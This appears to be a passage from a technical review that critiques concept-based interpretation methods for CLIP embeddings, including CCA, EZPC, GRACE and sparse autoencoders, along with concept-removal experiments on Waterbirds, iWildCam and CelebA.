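5. Set the concept dictionary to Y = Σ_I^(1/2) Q_I.

Whitening prevents strong but irrelevant variation from dominating. In the lighting example, it gives lighting and "dog" equal variance. Since only "dog" correlates with the captions, CCA puts it first, even though it had a quarter of the variance of lighting before whitening. Step 5 undoes the whitening so that the directions can rebuild the original image embeddings.

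CCA makes the images' scores uncorrelated, as ICA does, but the dictionary directions are generally not perpendicular, since YᵀY = Q_Iᵀ Σ_I Q_I. On ViT-L/14, the average absolute cosine between two of SCoCCA's directions is 0.07, compared with about 0.03 for random directions in 768 dimensions. Because the directions aren't perpendicular, the exact split of a similarity doesn't apply to them. Multiplying the paired CCA scores and adding up the products gives a similarity in the whitened space, not the one CLIP uses.

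Gordon and colleagues show that, on whitened embeddings, the part of CLIP's loss that raises the similarity of true pairs is proportional to the CCA objective. This makes CCA a natural way to strengthen the alignment without retraining, although the result covers only half of the loss.

CCA has the same problem as the SVD in choosing axes. Rotating the k image directions and the k text directions together in the whitened space leaves the total correlation unchanged, as acknowledged in the derivation in the paper's supplement. The SVD in step 4 settles the choice by ordering the directions from the highest correlation to the lowest, which doesn't favour sparse or nameable ones. Gordon and colleagues don't apply Varimax or any similar rotation. They name the directions by computing the average embedding of each ImageNet class and finding the one-to-one assignment of directions to classes with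 the highest total cosine. Every direction therefore gets a name, even if it matches no class well.

The concept bank consists of class prompts such as "An image of a beagle". If Gordon and colleagues paired each image with the prompt for its class, there were only 500 different texts, which span at most 499 dimensions after centring. The derivation assumes that Σ_T has an inverse, but in a space of 512 or 768 dimensions it would then have none. A pseudo-inverse or a small added constant would solve this, but at most 499 of the 500 directions could correlate with the texts.

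With such pairs, the meaning of the prompts would also have almost no effect. CCA gives the same image directions after any invertible linear transformation of the text embeddings. Such a transformation can turn 500 linearly independent prompt embeddings into 500 linearly independent random vectors, so replacing "An image of a beagle" with a random vector for the beagle class would give the same dictionary. CCA would then be equivalent to linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating labelled groups, and SCoCCA's good scores in the earlier benchmark would be due more to the class labels than to the text embeddings. A different, natural caption for every image would test cross-modal alignment better.

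Gordon and colleagues also applied the ImageNet dictionary to MSCOCO photographs and showed the four images with the highest weights on "microwave" and on "traffic light". SCoCCA's images clearly contain the objects. Varimax and SpLiCE returned whole kitchens for "microwave", and some of the competing methods' images for "traffic light" show ordinary roads or stop signs. These results are encouraging for SCoCCA, but two concepts are too few to rank the methods, and someone searching for scenes might prefer the kitchens.

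### One projection for images and labels

Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, take a different approach. Their method, EZPC, replaces CLIP's similarity with one that is a sum over named concepts from the start. It projects images and class names onto the same directions g_1, …, g_m and scores a class by

Σ_j (x · g_j)(t · g_j).

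The products leave no remainder, so they explain EZPC's decision exactly, but they explain CLIP's decision only to the extent that the two scores agree.

The directions start as the text embeddings of phrases such as "has feathers", which GPT-3 generated from the class names. There are 4,751 phrases for ImageNet. During training, a matching loss keeps each direction close to its phrase's embedding, and a reconstruction loss keeps EZPC's class probabilities close to CLIP's. The weight λ on the reconstruction loss sets the balance between the two.

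The phrases need this adjustment because they overlap. If their average cosine with one another is 0.5, the direction they share counts about a thousand times as much in the score as each other direction does on average, so differences between classes barely affect it. This could explain the results at low λ. The following scores come from ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, where CLIP scores 0.693. Each score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on the training classes and accuracy on the held-out classes.

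| λ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EZPC's score | 0.358 | 0.630 | 0.682 | 0.695 | 0.692 | 0.694 |

At λ = 100, however, unrelated concepts appeared among the strongest in the explanations, because the directions had moved away from their phrases but kept their names. We therefore can't tell from accuracy whether the names are still right. Ozdemir and colleagues used λ = 1 for most data sets, which gives up a little accuracy for better explanations.

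With these settings, EZPC stays much closer to CLIP than SpLiCE does:

| Data set | CLIP | EZPC | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.408 | 0.403 | 0.270 |
| ImageNet-100 | 0.693 | 0.682 | 0.389 |
| CUB (bird species) | 0.474 | 0.465 | 0.070 |
| ImageNet-1k | 0.530 | 0.481 | 0.300 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.362 | 0.352 | 0.282 |

The comparison favours EZPC somewhat, because its training includes imitating CLIP on 80% of the classes in each data set. GPT-3 also had the names of the held-out classes when it wrote the phrases. But when Ozdemir and colleagues trained EZPC on ImageNet-100 and applied it to bird species without further training, it scored 0.515 on the combined classes, compared with 0.526 for CLIP, so the projection transfers.

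The explanations mix what is in the image with what the class name suggests. For one image classified as "sea", the top concepts include a hammock and a paddleboard, neither of which is visible. For the cardinal, a red bird, they include "a red head" but also "a pack of dholes", which are wild dogs. Ozdemir and colleagues suggest noise in CLIP's embeddings and gaps in the vocabulary as possible causes. The modality offsets could be another cause. EZPC doesn't centre the embeddings, so every explanation includes, for each concept, the product of the average image's loading and the average text's loading. A concept for which this product is large would keep appearing in the top ten, whatever the image shows.

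Some evidence, from one species and two phrases, suggests that the directions also identify the right part of an image. In photographs of the indigo bunting, a small blue bird, the strongest response to "a blue-gray body" was on the bird in 96.7% of cases, compared with 1.7% for "a red face".

### Moving the words towards the images

Peirone and colleagues keep the words and try to preserve the similarities between images. Their method, GRACE, computes the cosine between an image and every word in a vocabulary, and a small network then reduces the influence of less relevant words. A softmax turns the results into positive weights w that add up to one. The rebuilt embedding is

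x̃ = wᵀCQ,

where the rows of C are the word vectors and Q is a learned orthogonal matrix. Without Q, the rebuilt image would be a weighted average of word vectors and would stay in the region of the texts. Q turns all the words together towards the images, without changing the cosine between any two words.

The main training loss has two terms. A contrastive term makes each rebuilt embedding more similar to its own original than to the other originals in the batch. A pairwise term is the squared difference between the tables of similarities before and after reconstruction:

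‖X̃X̃ᵀ − XXᵀ‖².

Per-item cosines can fail to capture this pairwise geometry. Two further terms encourage the weights to be sparse and to be similar for items with the same category label.

To choose Q, Peirone and colleagues compared four ways of moving the words. They trained on short video clips with a vocabulary of 700 concepts and tested on EgoMCQ, a set of 39,000 multiple-choice questions about which of five clips a text describes. Accuracy below is for questions whose clips come from different videos. Faithfulness measures how well the rebuilt embeddings preserve the answers obtained with the original embeddings. The last column is the rank correlation, multiplied by 100, between the similarity of two videos' concept weights and people's ratings of how alike the videos are.

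| Map applied to the words | Accuracy (%) | Faithfulness (%) | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (no change) | 75.9 | 67.1 | 53.9 |
| Orthogonal | 81.4 | 77.9 | 51.0 |
| Linear | 81.3 | 79.9 | 48.3 |
| MLP (a small neural network) | 81.1 | 80.4 | 47.9 |

Letting the words move more freely makes the reconstruction more faithful but makes the weights match human judgement less closely. The orthogonal map is a reasonable compromise, with 84% of the linear map's gain in faithfulness and about half of its loss in correlation. The evidence for the loss is weaker than for the gain, because the ratings cover 610 pairs of videos, which gives a single correlation a sampling error of about three points. Comparisons between the maps are more precise than this, since all four maps are evaluated on the same pairs, but the paper gives no confidence intervals.

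Peirone and colleagues explain the identity map's poor faithfulness by saying that it can't reconstruct the geometric relations between the samples. For given weights, however, Q has no effect on those relations, because

(wᵢᵀCQ)(wⱼᵀCQ)ᵀ = wᵢᵀCQQᵀCᵀwⱼ = wᵢᵀCCᵀwⱼ.

The orthogonal map can therefore directly help only with the contrastive term, which compares rebuilt embeddings with originals. Its benefit probably comes from moving the words across the gap. This may make it easier for the weights to fit the pairwise similarities, but the comparison doesn't test that. An orthogonal map also can't change how the words are arranged relative to one another, which may be why the linear map is slightly more faithful.

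On CLIP's ViT-B/32 image embeddings, GRACE loses less performance than SpLiCE but still loses a lot. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet is 61.9% with the original embeddings, 48.0% with GRACE and 42.9% with SpLiCE. In searches for the caption of a Flickr30k photograph, the right caption comes first 67.2% of the time with the original embeddings, 48.5% with GRACE and 36.4% with SpLiCE. The evaluation doesn't include the error in the pairwise similarities that GRACE is designed to preserve.

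Peirone and colleagues also tested whether image-word cosines are good evidence of what an image contains, despite the gap. They took EXPLAIN-R, a method that finds concepts by running a captioning model on each image, and replaced the captions with the words most similar to the image embedding. Faithfulness rose on all seven benchmarks, for example from 50% to 68% on ImageNet. But the right caption came first for 38% of Flickr30k photographs, down from 46%. Captions may describe the picture better, while cosines better reflect what the model has encoded, which matters more for interpreting an embedding.

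### Do images and texts have the same concepts?

All these remedies assume that shared concepts exist. The ICA study by Yamagiwa and colleagues offers the most independent evidence, because it compares models trained separately. They used word vectors for English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, with 50,000 words and 300 dimensions per language, and ran ICA on each language alone. Only then did they use translations, to match the axes by their correlations.

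The matched axes include first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants and meals. In a table of correlations between the first 100 English and Spanish axes, the matched pairs stand out clearly for ICA but much less for PCA. The paper orders the axes by average correlation, so the first 100 of the 300 are the best matches. In the smaller three-language study described earlier, many components did not recur reliably even within one language.

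Yamagiwa and colleagues paired the ImageNet photographs described earlier with vectors for English words that describe the 1,000 class names. They again ran ICA on each side before matching the axes, and concluded that the semantic axes are also consistent across images and words. The word vectors came from text alone, but the image model they were matched with was the one trained, like CLIP, to align images with text. That training could therefore explain part of the match.

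Matching many axes produces some correlation by chance. With 1,000 independent class averages and normally distributed scores, the best of 300 unrelated word axes would typically correlate at about 0.1 with a given image axis, and heavy-tailed scores could raise that. The size of the image-word correlations therefore matters more than whether the best matches form a visible diagonal.

A strong match between image and text axes shows that images and words vary in similar ways, but not that "dog" has the same direction for both in CLIP's space. ICA subtracts each group's mean and finds each group's axes separately, so this design can't detect a modality gap.

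Papadimitriou and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders on image and text embeddings together and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They gave each concept a modality score, which is its average loading on images divided by the sum of its average loadings on images and on texts. A concept scores 1 if it loads only on images, 0 if it loads only on texts, and 0.5 if its average loadings on the two are equal. In all four models they studied, almost all concepts were active almost exclusively for one modality.

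According to the paper's introduction, a large proportion of these concepts are almost perpendicular to the subspace that separates images from text, so they don't simply encode an item's modality. The abstract seems to contradict this, describing many of them as close to that subspace. The introduction's version fits the paper's conclusion better, since only directions largely outside that subspace could carry meaning common to both modalities.

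A threshold can make a unit active for only images or only texts, even when its direction is almost perpendicular to the gap between them. Suppose images lie at 0.4 along the gap direction and texts at −0.4. A "dog" unit in the autoencoder weights the "dog" content by 0.98 and the gap direction by 0.2, and it is active when the sum is above 0.2. If an image and a text both have a "dog" content of 0.25, the sum is 0.245 + 0.08 = 0.325 for the image, which activates the unit, and 0.245 − 0.08 = 0.165 for the text, which leaves it at zero. A second "dog" unit with a weight of −0.2 on the gap would be active for the text but not the image, so the dictionary would have separate "dog" units for images and texts.

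The Bridge Score measures whether such pairs belong together. For concepts i and j, it is

B_ij = (average of z_i × z_j over matching image-text pairs) × (cosine between their directions),

where z_i is the loading in the image's code and z_j the loading in the text's code. The two "dog" directions in the example have a cosine of 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92. If both concepts are active with loadings of 0.5 in 10% of the matching pairs, their score is 0.025 × 0.92 = 0.023. Suppose the image "dog" also occurs together with a text "beach" in 2% of the pairs, and that the two contents are perpendicular. The cosine is then −0.04, and the score is close to zero.

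Two concepts can also have a high Bridge Score because both are common. If each is active in half of all items, they will often occur together by chance, and the score doesn't subtract this chance overlap. A pair of common concepts with a modest cosine can therefore outscore a rare pair that matches perfectly.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Yamagiwa and colleagues subtract each group's average before looking for axes, while Papadimitriou and colleagues' autoencoders must reproduce the gap between modalities as well as the content. Part of the single-modality result may therefore come from the threshold and the offset. One could test this by subtracting each modality's average, retraining the autoencoders and recomputing the modality scores. If most concepts were then active for both images and texts, the offset would be the main cause; otherwise, the two modalities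 would differ in content or shape as well.

An orthogonal dictionary has no threshold, so every image and every text has a loading on every direction. This makes the concepts look shared even when they aren't. A fairer test would take captioned photographs and, for each direction, correlate the images' loadings with their captions' loadings. Constant offsets and differences in scale along a direction don't affect the correlation. A direction with a correlation near zero would have no demonstrated meaning in text, whatever descriptions Algorithm 3 returned for it. Zhao and colleagues base their claim that the image and text concepts are well aligned on galleries and retrieved descriptions, and they don't report these correlations.

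## What happens when a concept is removed or changed

Galleries and text labels show which images and words are associated with a direction. To test whether the direction affects CLIP's answers, an analyst can change an image's loading on it, usually to zero, then rebuild the embedding and classify it again.

With an orthogonal dictionary, removing concept j from the rebuilt embedding x̂ gives

x̂ − z_j y_j.

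Removing concept j leaves an embedding that is perpendicular to y_j and has the same loadings on the other concepts. Removing "beach" from the dog on the beach changes the loadings from (0.48, 0.64) to (0.48, 0). If the concept directions overlap, setting a concept's weight to zero can leave part of that concept in the embedding. With "beach" at (1, 0, 0) and "sea" at (0.8, 0.6, 0), an image coded as half "beach" and half "sea" still has an inner product of 0.4 with "beach" after the "beach" weight is set to zero.

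The effect on a classification follows directly. Let ℓ_1j and ℓ_2j be the loadings of two class texts on concept j. Removing the concept lowers the first class's lead over the second by

z_j (ℓ_1j − ℓ_2j).

A concept on which both texts load equally therefore can't affect the choice between them. Removing a concept from every image gives the same scores as removing it from the class texts, because both edits subtract z_j ℓ_j from each score.

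### When one direction mixes two attributes

Suppose bird type and background have perpendicular directions, and each is coded as 1 for water and −1 for land. An analyst removes a learned direction as a background concept, but that direction is 0.6 times the bird-type direction plus 0.8 times the background direction.

| Image | Bird type and background before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1, 1) | (0.16, −0.12) |
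| Waterbird on land | (1, −1) | (1.12, −0.84) |
| Landbird on land | (−1, −1) | (−0.16, 0.12) |
| Landbird on water | (−1, 1) | (−1.12, 0.84) |

Birds on the "wrong" background become easier to classify, but birds on their usual background lose 84% of the bird signal. Varimax blends two concepts in this way when they occur together often enough.

Removing a concept can also leave information about it behind. If most dogs in a collection are on grass, a classifier trained on embeddings without the "grass" direction can still guess whether grass is present from the "dog" loading.

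### Removing backgrounds, locations and glasses

Zhao and colleagues tested removing concepts on three data sets where an irrelevant feature may mislead CLIP. They rebuilt the 50-concept reconstructions of ViT-B/32 embeddings described earlier without the concepts they judged spurious. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of class and irrelevant feature where the model is least accurate. Macro-recall is the share of each class's images that are classified correctly, averaged over the classes.

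| Data set and measure | CLIP | All 50 concepts | Spurious concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average accuracy | 84.8% | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 38.1% | 39.0% | 60.7% |
| Waterbirds, gap in points | 46.7 | 46.5 | 28.9 |
| iWildCam, accuracy | 6.23% | 3.83% | 18.8% |
| iWildCam, macro-recall | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| CelebA, average accuracy | 81.2% | 78.1% | 82.6% |
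| CelebA, worst group | 74.2% | 74.9% | 75.1% |
| CelebA, gap in points | 7.0 | 3.2 | 7.5 |

The strongest result is on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds so that most waterbirds appear over water. The abstract of Zhao and colleagues' 2026 journal version repeats the claim of a "22.6% increase" in worst-group accuracy, meaning 22.6 percentage points. The middle column shows that 21.7 of those points come from removing concepts and only 0.9 from the factorisation. Average accuracy also rose, so the removal can't have damaged the bird signal as badly as in the invented example.

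Zhao and colleagues don't report which group was the worst. According to *SegDebias* (2025), a method for correcting such biases in CLIP, waterbirds on land make up only 2% of the training set. If they were the worst group, the figure would come from about 100 images and have a sampling error of about five points, which is much smaller than the increase.

It is less certain that removing the background caused the increase. Setting a loading to zero also removes the concept's average contribution, which can shift every image towards one class. Suppose a concept has a loading of 0.3 on land images and 0.1 on water images, and each unit of loading lowers the "waterbird" score by 0.1 relative to "landbird". Removing the concept raises the relative "waterbird" score by 0.03 on land and 0.01 on water. Part of the change is therefore a general shift towards "waterbird", which would help if CLIP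 already called too many birds landbirds. Setting every loading to the concept's average, 0.2, would remove the difference between backgrounds without that shift. Zhao and colleagues didn't try this, and they didn't remove the same number of randomly chosen concepts as a control.

A control matters most for iWildCam, a collection of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Accuracy tripled, but macro-recall reached only 0.006. Giving every image the same label would produce a macro-recall of 1/182, or about 0.0055, and could reach 18.8% accuracy if that label were correct for 18.8% of the images. The removal may therefore have made CLIP choose a common class more often without making it better at telling animals apart. Zhao and colleagues also report a "micro-F1" of 0.001 to 0.003. Micro-F1 equals accuracy when every image has one label, so these similarly low figures must be averages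 over classes.

On CelebA, the hair-colour task, removing the concepts for eyeglasses raised worst-group accuracy by 0.2 points over the full reconstruction, equivalent to one image in a group of 500. Average accuracy rose by 4.5 points, so the gap between average and worst-group accuracy more than doubled, from 3.2 to 7.5 points. The reconstruction had the smallest gap mainly because its average was the lowest, so the gap alone is a poor measure of success. *SAGE* (2025), another debiasing method, reports the harmonic mean of average and worst-group accuracy instead. On CelebA, that measure would be 77.5 for CLIP, 76.5 for the reconstruction and 78.7 after removal, a small improvement.

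Zhao and colleagues write that they achieved the CelebA result with 5% of the original embedding dimensions, but their 50 concepts amount to 9.8% of the 512 dimensions. The 5% would be right if they had removed about half of the concepts, but they don't report how many they removed on any data set.

### Choosing what to remove

Zhao and colleagues chose the spurious concepts by comparing the concept directions with text embeddings. For Waterbirds, they generated descriptions of the form "A {bird_type} with a {background_type} background". A concept counted as spurious if its top descriptions shared a background but named different birds. For iWildCam, they wrote one set of descriptions about animals and another about locations, and looked for concepts that matched the locations. For CelebA, the two sets described hair colour and eyeglasses.

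This procedure requires no labels on individual images, which helps when labels are expensive. But someone must already suspect that the background, the location or the glasses mislead the model, because the procedure only finds directions for a suspected problem. Zhao and colleagues call the selection automatic, but they give no threshold for how strongly a concept must match the irrelevant feature. An analyst could therefore try several thresholds and keep the one with the best accuracy, which would inflate the results.

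Eyeglasses are also an unusual choice for CelebA. *SegDebias* cites earlier findings that CLIP often relies on gendered facial features to predict hair colour. Studies usually compare groups such as blond women and blond men, so Zhao and colleagues' worst-group figures for CelebA are probably not comparable with those in most other work.

Bhalla and colleagues could choose what to remove more directly, because every direction in SpLiCE is a word. On CelebA, they set the weights on "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero. Zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy on gender fell only from 97% to 96%. With a trained linear classifier, accuracy fell from 88% to 59% on glasses and from 89% to 85% on gender. Measuring a second attribute helps check whether an edit removes more than intended, and Zhao and colleagues' tests don't include such a check.

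For the Waterbirds dataset, Bhalla and colleagues removed "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and all two-word phrases containing "forest". A linear classifier's accuracy on land backgrounds rose from 48% to 60% for waterbirds and fell from 98% to 97% for landbirds. They picked the words by hand and report no results for birds on water. Because the classifier was trained for the task, these figures can't be compared directly with Zhao and colleagues' zero-shot results.

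### The missing comparisons

Zhao and colleagues compare their edited embeddings only with CLIP and with their own reconstruction. Several other methods reduce such errors without retraining CLIP. RoboShot, from *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (2023), uses a language model to identify harmful and helpful features, then removes the harmful directions from the embeddings and strengthens the helpful ones. Both steps contributed to its results. A concept dictionary would also allow helpful features to be strengthened, by increasing the loadings on wanted concepts. TIE*, which *SAGE* names along with RoboShot as a recent state-of-the-art method, uses text prompts to guess each image's irrelevant feature and removes its influence from the image embedding.

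The published results suggest that Zhao and colleagues' 22.6 points are not exceptional:

- *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports a gain of 44.6 points in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, also with ViT-B/32.
- *PRISM* (2025) lists results for Orth-Cali, which edits only the class texts and needs no images. On ViT-L/14, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 36.4% to 68.8%, while average accuracy fell from 89.3% to 84.5%.

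These figures don't show how the methods rank. The calibration study also reports a gain of 19.1 points in average accuracy, so its unmodified CLIP can't have scored above 80.9%, whereas Zhao and colleagues report 84.8% for theirs. The two studies must have used different prompts, images or model weights. A fair test would run all the methods on the same embeddings. It should also include the simple baseline of mentioning the groups in the prompts, as *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) does.

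### Swapping one class for another

Gordon and colleagues tested two kinds of edit on the 500 ImageNet classes of the SCoCCA benchmark and measured the effects with a classifier they trained on ImageNet. In ablation, they set the loading for the image's class to zero and measured the fall in the classifier's probability for that class. In insertion, they moved the loading to another class's concept and measured the rise in the new class's probability. They tested insertion on all pairs from about 15% of the classes.

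| Method | Ablation, ViT-L/14 | Insertion, ViT-L/14 | Ablation, ViT-B/32 | Insertion, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoCCA | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Varimax | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| SpLiCE | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| TCAV | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| K-means | 0.47 | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.39 |
| NMF | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | −0.19 |

Poor reconstruction can inflate the ablation score, because the score compares the edited embedding with the original rather than with the unedited reconstruction. If rebuilding an image lowers its class's probability from 0.95 to 0.45, the method scores 0.50 before removing any concept. This may partly explain why TCAV has the highest ablation score despite a reconstruction cosine of only 0.50.

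Insertion is harder to pass by accident, because a damaged embedding is unlikely to resemble one particular new class. TCAV's score drops to 0.10, while Varimax still reaches 0.75. This is good evidence for the Varimax directions, which Gordon and colleagues computed without class labels. But as with sparsity, there is no comparison with an unrotated SVD, so we don't know how much of the effect comes from the rotation.

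Some of the insertion scores can't be right as described. An image's class probabilities add up to one, so with about 74 possible new classes, their average probability before the edit is at most 0.014. The average can't fall by more than that, yet K-means has scores of −0.09 and −0.39. The ranking may stay the same after a correction, but the values need checking.

The test also favours dictionaries that separate the classes, because both edits rely on the one-to-one matching of concepts to classes described earlier. A dictionary with directions for "wings", "red" and "outdoors" might describe photographs very well but would score badly, because none of those concepts decides the class alone. SpLiCE has a similar disadvantage. If it describes a beagle as "beagle", "hound" and "puppy", removing "beagle" leaves two words that still indicate a dog.

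A third score is meant to measure whether an edit preserves the rest of the image. It is the cosine between the original embedding with the old class's average direction removed and the edited embedding with the new class's average direction removed. On ViT-L/14, SCoCCA scores 0.76 and Varimax 0.67. K-means scores 0.74, even though its edited embedding is always a cluster centre and contains nothing specific to the photograph. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an edit preserves an image's details.

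### Edits after the model has finished

Removing a concept tests whether its direction matters for a particular decision, which galleries and fidelity scores don't measure. It can show that a concept with a convincing gallery has no effect on the choice between two classes, or that a direction with little energy determines that choice.

However, all these edits change the final embedding, after CLIP's image encoder has run. In zero-shot classification, only an inner product with each class text remains, so one can calculate an edit's effect from the loadings without making the edit. The accuracy figures show whether the edit helps on real images, but not whether CLIP represents "background" as a separate unit in its earlier layers or how it gets from pixels to that direction. An edit can also produce a vector that CLIP would never assign to a real photograph.

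To study the network's computation, researchers would have to change activations inside the network and run the remaining layers, or change the input photograph. Waterbirds would suit the second approach because its images are composites. Researchers could paste the same bird onto land and water backgrounds and compute the loadings of both images. The loadings on the concepts that Zhao and colleagues removed should change with the background and stay nearly constant when only the bird changes.
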